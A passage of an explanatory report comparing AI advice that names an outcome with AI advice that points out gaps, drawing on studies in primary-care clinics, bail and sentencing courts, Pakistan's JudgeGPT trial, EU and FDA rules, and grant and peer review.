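The reduction in testing errors was the least certain, with a plausible range of 1% to 19%. The raters judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. A clinician who always asked about allergies but recorded the answer only after an alert would appear to have made one fewer error. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

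Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those whose alerts were hidden. The clinicians who saw alerts may have given better care, or they may only have written notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

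Patients whose clinicians had AI Consult did not report feeling much better than other patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### Did patients do better in the randomized trial?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed patients more closely. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

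Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for instance, treated 1,088 of the patients with AI and only 401 of those without.

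The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect when most patients at such clinics recover anyway. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

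As in the first study, experts gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But the tool had no detectable effect on how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, or on how they managed high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Better records may therefore overstate how much care improved.

Rare successes can matter a lot without showing up in such averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, or how often an alert leads to a pointless referral.

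No clinicians in either study received a plain recommendation. The studies show what happened when Penda added an error-checking tool to ordinary care, but not whether clinicians would have done better or worse if GPT-4o had named a diagnosis instead.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts start to ignore them, including the important ones. This alert fatigue is a particular risk for advice that points out gaps, because almost every medical record lacks something.

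When Penda tested AI Consult, early versions produced too many red alerts about missing parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say the missing items were not unreasonable to ask for, but recording all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too drastically, so Penda made the tool more lenient. An alert can therefore be correct but not worth showing. Relying on clinicians to ask for help was not a good alternative, because they had used an earlier, on-request version in only about 60% of visits.

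To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first, the share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. A clinic can manage its staff this way, but ranking judges by how often they resolved a program's alerts would threaten their independence.

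Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from their trial, in which clinicians had no extra incentive to follow the tool. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered about 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

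An override rate alone does not show who was wrong. These experts mostly blamed the clinicians, but they judged from records, and a clinician may know something the records leave out. The tool also made mistakes. One clinician in the earlier study complained that it flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

The colours were a rough guide to diagnostic errors. Korom and colleagues' raters found such an error in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician who relied on the green tick would therefore have missed many errors. For tests, the colours were no guide, with error rates of 29% after red, 33% after yellow and 31% after green. This is discouraging for gap-finding advice, because an unordered test is the most obvious example of a missing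 consideration, although few visits ended with a red alert about tests.

### The order of advice and the effect of wrong advice

Most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis have tested models that suggest answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The difference was not significant, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources.

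In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others used it as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. The AI therefore helped physicians in either order, whereas in the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who decided first hardly used it.

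Asking doctors to give their view first can also affect the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a doctor's views can make a model's recommendations better or worse. To address this, the paper's instructions for one assistant tell it to ask whether the doctor wants to share an assessment before it begins. If the doctor declines, the assistant analyses the case independently and lists the evidence against each possible diagnosis.

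The clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from an experiment that didn't use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

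These radiologists were much worse at resisting bad advice than the sepsis physicians. This may be partly because the radiologists first saw a run of correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the AI that the sepsis physicians didn't have. The tasks also differed, since a physician can accept one part of a two-part sepsis plan and change the other, while a mammogram gets a single rating. Adapting the AI's advice may therefore help less in diagnosis than in treatment.

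### The American rule on single answers

American regulators treat software that gives one answer differently from software that offers options. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software that counts as a device may need its review before it goes on sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
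2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The distinction between one answer and several comes from the FDA's reading of the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the agency's 2022 guidance, which treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific output, but said it could be exempt if it gave a list of options. A risk score for a particular disease also counted as a specific output, so the medical equivalent of "72% likely to be dismissed" would have made the software a device.

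The FDA relaxed this in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. A single output still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts the risk of future heart problems. Software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, because a doctor may not have time to check the basis for such an urgent warning.

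Covington's *5 key takeaways from fdas revised clinical decision support cds software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's new policy does not explain how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate. That is often what the doctor wants to know, and in the sepsis experiment, the experts rated as many as four plans equally good for a single patient. The FDA can also withdraw the policy, since it has only chosen not to enforce the rule.

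Gap-finding advice fits the exemption more easily. The guidance allows reminders, warnings about drug interactions, and lists of next steps to consider. It also recommends telling the doctor when input data are missing, although this covers only data the software expects. It advises developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload, which is sensible given Penda's experience with alerts.

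The FDA is concerned about automation bias, its term for over-reliance on automated suggestions. Officials explained in a public briefing, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no alert appeared. The second error is the main danger of a green tick, and a tool can cause it without recommending a treatment.

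In the sepsis experiment, physicians given a list of options did no better than those given a single recommendation, and they were less able to tell good advice from bad. This does not support the assumption that a list protects doctors better, yet the list would have met the FDA's third condition and the single recommendation would not. The FDA also accepts a ranked list, so a developer could meet the condition by putting two alternatives below the software's preferred answer, even though a doctor in a hurry may read only the first line.

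## What is known from courts and tribunals?

The most studied AI advice in courts is the defendant's risk score. It usually comes with a recommended decision, so it is closer to giving a verdict than to pointing out a gap. Researchers have studied how these scores affected many thousands of real cases. There is much less evidence on advice that points out gaps, and it consists mainly of judges describing how they use such advice.

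### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for two groups of convicted offenders. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation of "diversion", meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just above and just below the tool's cutoffs. These offenders are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below. Even so, judges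 diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

The scores changed which nonviolent offenders went to prison, but not how many. If judges had become better at picking out the dangerous ones, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied with them. A judge who overrules a high score for a 19-year-old may accept the forecast and still think prison is the wrong sentence, so calling this under-reliance would be misleading. A sensitivity analysis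 showing that the score is high mainly because of the defendant's age would let the judge decide how much age should count.

Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state as a whole, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges using their discretion were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

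Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the tool could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection. A judge may face a public outcry for releasing someone who reoffends, but hardly anyone notices when a judge jails someone who would have done no harm.

### A recommendation as cover for the judge

A change in Kentucky's bail rules made it possible to test this idea. Judges there set bail during short phone calls with court staff, who told them whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to demand money bail (a deposit that defendants must pay to leave jail) from anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so a judge who already considered the level learned nothing new about the defendant.

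*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk cases, using high-risk cases as the comparison. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases, and attributes a rise of 30–40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. In a further check, decisions without money bail also became more common, by about 15 percentage points, for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without any tool.

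Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court if released without money bail, and a 40% chance that demanding money will keep the defendant in jail. The judge gives the blame for a bad release a weight of 3 and the harm of needless detention a weight of 1. The expected downside is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for release and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for money bail, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the expected downside of release falls to 0.3 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's forecast is still 20%.

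The data fit this account but do not prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because that was the easiest thing to do in a call lasting a few minutes. The study also does not show that the new decisions were better. Protecting judges from blame helps if fear of blame was making them too harsh, but a recommendation to detain would give the same protection to a judge who is already too harsh. Albright also reports, in slides on the same research, that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level.

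Advice that points out gaps gives judges much less protection from blame, because nobody can blame a list of missing documents for a release. But it may make judges defensive in another way. A judge who knows the software has recorded that a specialist's letter is missing may adjourn to obtain it, even when the letter could hardly affect the decision, because ignoring a recorded warning would look bad on appeal.

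More lenient bail terms also did not greatly reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) describes reforms built around risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia as having little or no effect on incarceration rates. Money bail does not always lead to detention, since some people pay and go home.

### Judges who follow the score and judges who overrule it

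The scores might do more good if judges followed them more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, compared judges who differed in how often they followed recommendations to release. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in reoffending and smaller racial disparities in detention.

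RAND concludes that the stricter judges could release more people without endangering the public. That is plausible, but the study compared different judges rather than changing how any judge used the tool. A judge who agrees with most release recommendations may be a lenient one who would release many people even without the tool.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than it would have, and most did no better than random. The remaining judges were more accurate than the algorithm. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), these better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more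 likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges, but the results suggest that an advisory AI could help by pointing out gaps without naming an outcome. For example, it could warn a judge that an address is weak evidence, or ask about an aggravating fact that the score leaves out.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A meta-analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found small falls in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The strongest evidence is the randomized trial in Dane County, where the score did not detectably change judges' error rates. The benefits in earlier simulations were much larger. In one, letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial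 cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%.

The tools are only moderately accurate. In one review, pretrial tools gave a higher risk score to a defendant who went on to offend or miss court than to one who did not 64–73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Judges also pursue aims other than prediction, as in Virginia.

The review finds no sign that judges defer blindly to the scores, and presents this as some reassurance about over-reliance. But it covers mostly simple American checklists, which reduce a case to a number and give no reasons. Judges may find it much harder to resist a persuasive draft written by a language model that has read the whole file.

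### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest test of such a model in court is a field experiment in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for the country's trial judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches a library of about 129,000 rulings and statutes. For each question, it retrieves the ten most relevant passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

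The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it in their work, including how to check its citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Judges who got JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures sent about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while those who got JudgeGPT and the general course sent about 25 more.

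Courts with more JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. In a district where a fifth of the judges had early access and targeted training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Court records ran only to the end of 2024, before the two smaller arms had started, so Mehmood and colleagues could not base this estimate on a comparison of the three arms. They instead compared districts by the share of their judges in the first group of 487. That share depends partly on how many judges volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons.

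The gain is also so large that JudgeGPT probably does not explain all of it. A fifth of the about 20 judges in an average district is four, and each would account for roughly 460 extra cases. A judge who used JudgeGPT in every month it was available in 2024 would, on average, have had fewer than 160 conversations with it, although one conversation can produce a template for many orders.

The researchers found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, although it is too early to know how many rulings higher courts will overturn. The researchers also had a language model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% for judges without access. That difference could be due to chance, and a language model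 may favour prose that a similar model helped to write. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample matched the model's choices about 71% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other's (73%). These ratings cover how well a ruling is written and reasoned, so they don't show whether the right party won.

The chat logs record how judges use an assistant that can give either kind of advice. For some of the main tasks, the figures below give the average share of a judge's conversations that involved each task.

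| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General questions about the law | 39.7% |
| Improving the judge's own text | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
| Deciding what the ruling should be | 7.8% |
| Criticizing an argument or a draft | 1.5% |

In about a fifth of prompts, judges handed substantive judgment over to JudgeGPT. They supplied the facts and asked it to choose the outcome, work out the reasons or write the ruling, with little guidance. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Judges sought feedback on their own draft or reasoning in only about 4% of conversations.

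Targeted training moved judges towards editing and summarizing, and away from general legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer. It also seems to have led more of them to decide first and then have the AI write up the decision. That protects the judge's independence, but it means the AI doesn't criticize the decision. Every one of these judges could have asked for objections by typing a sentence, but they hardly ever did. A court that wants its judges to hear objections will probably have to build them into the software, as Penda's clinics did when too few clinicians used a tool that responded only on request.

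### How American judges test briefs and drafts

Judges in the United States also use AI mainly for finding and reading material. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, more than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). About a fifth formally banned AI in their chambers, and 45.5% said that the court administration had provided no training. With so few replies, judges with strong views on AI may be over-represented. The survey report, as quoted in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, describes AI as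 "not yet a routine, embedded part" of most judges' decision-making.

Some judges use AI to look for gaps. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told the Washington Post that before a hearing he might ask AI for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). A judge who did this only for the plaintiff's brief would be better prepared to doubt that side, so fairness would require the same request for both briefs.

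In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes an informal experiment with a voting-rights case that had about 80 witnesses. After publishing his ruling, he asked an AI tool to write findings on one of the claims. Only two or three of the twelve pages it produced were relevant. The tool used the legal test that he and the plaintiffs considered correct, but he suspects it did so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. An AI with that bias, if asked to point out gaps, would raise more objections on behalf of whichever side wrote more.

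A second, much more detailed prompt produced specific and accurate examples. However, it was limited to evidence of how the law had restricted the plaintiffs' speech and did not cover evidence that it hadn't. When he wrote the article, Rodriguez did not use such tools to draft the rulings he issued. He warned that a judge might anchor on their output, but thought they could be used to question a finished draft. His chambers were already using software that scores how well the cited source supports each sentence of a draft.

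*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide to using AI in a judge's office, builds similar checks into drafting. One prompt has the model look for any claimed error by the lower court that the draft fails to address, then ask the judge how to deal with each omission. Another has it look for factual statements that the record does not support. Both are modest forms of gap-finding whose results can be checked, but they come after the court has chosen its direction, so they are more likely to help complete a ruling than change it.

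In *Invisible Judgments*, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes software that intervenes earlier. It would ask the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, then display that framing beside the parties'. If the judge's framing follows one brief almost word for word, the judge may have anchored on it. The software would also record the judge's first leaning and show it again at the end, and flag facts the judge seems to be assuming without support. Dominguez Braswell already gets some of this from standing instructions to a chatbot, but finds that it works inconsistently. She warns that a bad checkpoint of this kind could harden a first instinct, and says designers should test whether the checkpoints work.

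None of these judges has measured whether the checks improve rulings. The closest thing to an evaluation is a Lawfare article on the quality of language models' arguments, which describes giving the models questions from real appeal hearings. On one question from the 2024 TikTok case, a model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer made only after a judge pressed him. But when a question contained an invented account of a precedent, the model treated it as true and based its reasoning on it. A judge who misremembers a case could therefore get fluent objections based on her mistake.

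### Points that neither side has raised

In the disability appeal, suppose the AI finds a rule that neither the worker nor the benefits office has mentioned, under which insurance continues for three months after a job ends. If the judge allows the appeal on that ground without telling either side, the office loses without a chance to respond, though it might have had a good reply, such as an exception to the rule.

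Many legal systems restrict judges from deciding a case on a point the parties had no chance to address. France's code of civil procedure bars judges from basing a decision on a legal ground they raised themselves unless they first invite the parties to comment. Germany's code has a similar rule for points that a party has evidently overlooked. In arbitration, a court may refuse to enforce a foreign award if the losing side was unable to present its case.

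American courts put more emphasis on letting the parties choose their arguments. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside a ruling because the appeal judges had invited outside groups to argue a question that the defendant had not raised, and had then decided the case on it. Inviting comments is therefore not always enough to justify deciding a case on a question the judges raised themselves.

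Dominguez Braswell recognizes that her own proposal carries this danger, and suggests limiting the system to the parties' submissions. It could still point out the missing rheumatologist's letter, because the family doctor's referral is in the file. But it could not point out the overlooked insurance rule, which may be the most valuable thing it could find.

But judges already raise points of their own. They read cases that nobody cited, their clerks find gaps in the briefs, and they ask lawyers about both at the hearing. Even in *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court accepted that judges need not stick to counsel's precise arguments. The parties need a chance to respond, whether the point came from a clerk, a colleague or a program.

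The reply is especially strong for benefit appeals, where claimants often have no lawyer. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four Supreme Court justices described American social security hearings as inquisitorial. The judge must investigate the facts and develop the arguments on both sides. Software that finds a missing medical record helps the judge carry out this legal duty.

The case for pointing out gaps is weaker where the law deliberately leaves a point to the parties. In France, for example, a judge may not raise on her own initiative the fact that the time limit for suing has expired. If the defendant forgets to mention it, an AI that points it out has told the judge something she must not use. A program can also find six new points in every case, where a clerk might find one in a difficult case, and each point the judge takes up may mean another round of written comments.

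Finding a gap early can save the court work. The judge can ask both sides about the insurance rule if the AI finds it before the hearing, but she may have to reopen the case if the AI finds it while testing a draft ruling. Checks on a finished draft are therefore best suited to errors in the draft itself, such as an unanswered argument or an unsupported statement.

Facts from outside the file need more care than legal arguments. If the AI adds that joint diseases often develop for months before the first visit to a doctor, it is in effect giving medical evidence that neither side can cross-examine. The judge might lean towards an earlier onset because of the remark without ever mentioning it in her ruling. The parties also cannot answer a recommendation such as "72% likely to be dismissed" if they do not know the judge has seen it, and even if they do know, it gives them no argument to rebut.

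### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not distinguish between AI that names an outcome and AI that points out gaps. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. By default, both kinds of AI would be high-risk when used in these ways. Their makers would have to manage risks, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them, with attention to the danger of over-reliance.

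The Act makes an exception for a system that poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task. The Act's preamble gives examples such as indexing, searching and translating documents, so a tool that sorts the worker's medical records by date would probably qualify. A system can also qualify by improving the result of work that a person has already completed, and the preamble gives the example of polishing a document's language.

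Gap-finding advice does not fit these exceptions neatly. A check for missing page references in a finished draft might qualify. A warning that the appeal would succeed if the illness began three months earlier is meant to influence the outcome, and the better it does so, the less likely it is to qualify. The exceptions also exclude any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour. A tool that estimates when the worker fell ill might well do that.

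The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group of uses.

Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the rules depend on how people use a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU law restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid these restrictions, and the lender could not explain how the score came about.

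The ruling concerned lending, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning applies to courts. If it does apply, a judge's signature would not be enough to settle whether a decision was automated. A tribunal that dismissed nearly every appeal with a forecast above 70% would resemble SCHUFA's lenders. Virginia's judges would not, because they rejected more than half of the diversion recommendations. A list of gaps contains no score for a judge to rely on. But if the software computes a verdict, does not display it, and selects objections that support it, the list could sway the judge just as much, and the worker would have no number to challenge.

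## What is known from grant and peer review?

Organisations that choose between written proposals have tried both kinds of advice on real applications. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested AI advice that gave a verdict and measured the decisions people made with it. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used advice that gave no verdict, on a much larger scale, but mostly measured what people thought of it.

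### Pass-or-fail advice, with and without reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to an MIT Solve competition, making 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's pass-or-fail recommendations, and a third saw the same recommendations with written reasons. The model was GPT-4, and the screeners were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community, according to the first report of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024).

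The results have changed as the researchers revised their analysis. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and giving reasons brought no further improvement. In the latest version, which co-author Charles Ayoubi was due to present at a TECHNIS webinar in November 2026, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reasons made people more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry, so they rejected more entries that independent experts would have let through.

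Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest paper, reports that people who never saw the AI's advice agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups that saw it. The AI's reasons therefore seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many.

Following more of an AI's recommendations to reject can improve decisions. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 60 entries and is right about 48 of them. If giving reasons made people follow 85% of these recommendations instead of 70%, whether the AI was right or wrong, they would correctly reject about seven more entries and wrongly reject about two more. Decisions did not improve in the experiment, so either the AI's rejections were wrong much more often than in this example, or the reasons were most persuasive where the AI was wrong. The researchers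 favour the second explanation. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that they found written reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and does not follow it.

The 2024 version used mouse movements to track how closely screeners engaged with the AI's advice. When the AI failed an entry on an objective criterion, closer engagement led to more overrides, particularly if the AI had given reasons. On subjective criteria, closer engagement led to more agreement. Screeners may have been able to check the AI's claims about objective criteria but not its subjective judgments. The main results have changed since that version, so this finding may not hold either.

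The experiment is evidence against adding an explanation to a verdict. It does not test gap-finding advice, because everyone who saw reasons also saw the verdict they supported, and nobody saw objections to that verdict. For example, a screener told to reject a cheap ultrasound device because it has had no field trial learns about a gap but is also told what to conclude from it. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest testing reasons for both passing and rejecting an entry, which would be closer to a test of gap-finding advice.

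The effect on rejections is still a reason for caution about software that lists gaps. Nearly every gap in a proposal is a weakness, so a list of gaps is also an argument for rejecting it, even if the software doesn't recommend rejection. In the disability appeal, by contrast, the missing letter from the rheumatologist could help either side.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

MIT Solve later built its own screening tool with researchers from Harvard and the University of Washington. The tool estimates each entry's chance of passing, then sorts entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff decide the last group. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit of 80 entries that the tool had passed or failed, in which people agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that people would have failed. This is the less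 harmful error at this stage, because later reviewers can still reject the entry.

The tool was much less reliable at identifying what was wrong with an entry. When the tool and staff both failed an entry, staff thought at least one of the reasons it selected was wrong 53% of the time. Most of these mistakes were about how well the idea fitted the competition or how it used technology. The tool's written summaries were better, and staff judged 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

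A tool can therefore sort proposals well but identify their faults poorly. If MIT Solve had shown staff only the selected reasons, it would have withheld the verdicts, which were the more accurate part of the output.

### A review with no score

AAAI received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added a clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not recommend acceptance or rejection. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the senior reviewers who chose which papers went on to a second round could read both the human and AI reviews.

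A language model wrote each review in stages. It examined the paper's problem framing, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance compared with earlier work. It could run code to check calculations and could search the web for related research. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Writing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

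The finished reviews listed strengths as well as weaknesses, so they were more like Tim Miller's evaluative AI than a plain list of gaps. An experienced reader could probably often guess from the balance of strengths and weaknesses whether the model would have accepted the paper.

AAAI then surveyed authors and reviewers, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, the AI reviews were rated better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). The AI reviews scored worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

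Among reviewers, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

### Why usefulness does not show better decisions

Nobody knows whether the 13.8% changed their minds for the better. The figure may also understate the AI's influence, because people are poor judges of what has swayed them, as the dice experiment with German lawyers showed.

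The comparison with human reviews also has problems. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and the AI's lead was larger among authors. Authors may resent a human review that came with a low score, and the AI reviews never came with one. Participation was also voluntary. Authors submitted 575 ratings of AI reviews, so they rated the AI reviews of at most 2.5% of the papers.

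AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so there was no comparison group. It could have withheld the review from a random tenth of the papers, about 2,300, and had independent experts judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which papers had received an AI review. This would have tested whether advice without a verdict improves decisions.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a Harvard study from autumn 2026, former journal editors and an AI judge also preferred AI feedback on unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. The study did not assess publication outcomes, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). Feedback that helps an author revise a draft may not help an editor choose which draft to publish.

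### Which weaknesses the AAAI system caught

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors, as CriticGPT's developers did with code. They took papers from the previous year's conference and had a language model insert a weakness into each copy. Another model judged whether the resulting review identified it. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

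| Type of planted weakness | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story (framing of the problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All 783 weaknesses | 43% | 64% |

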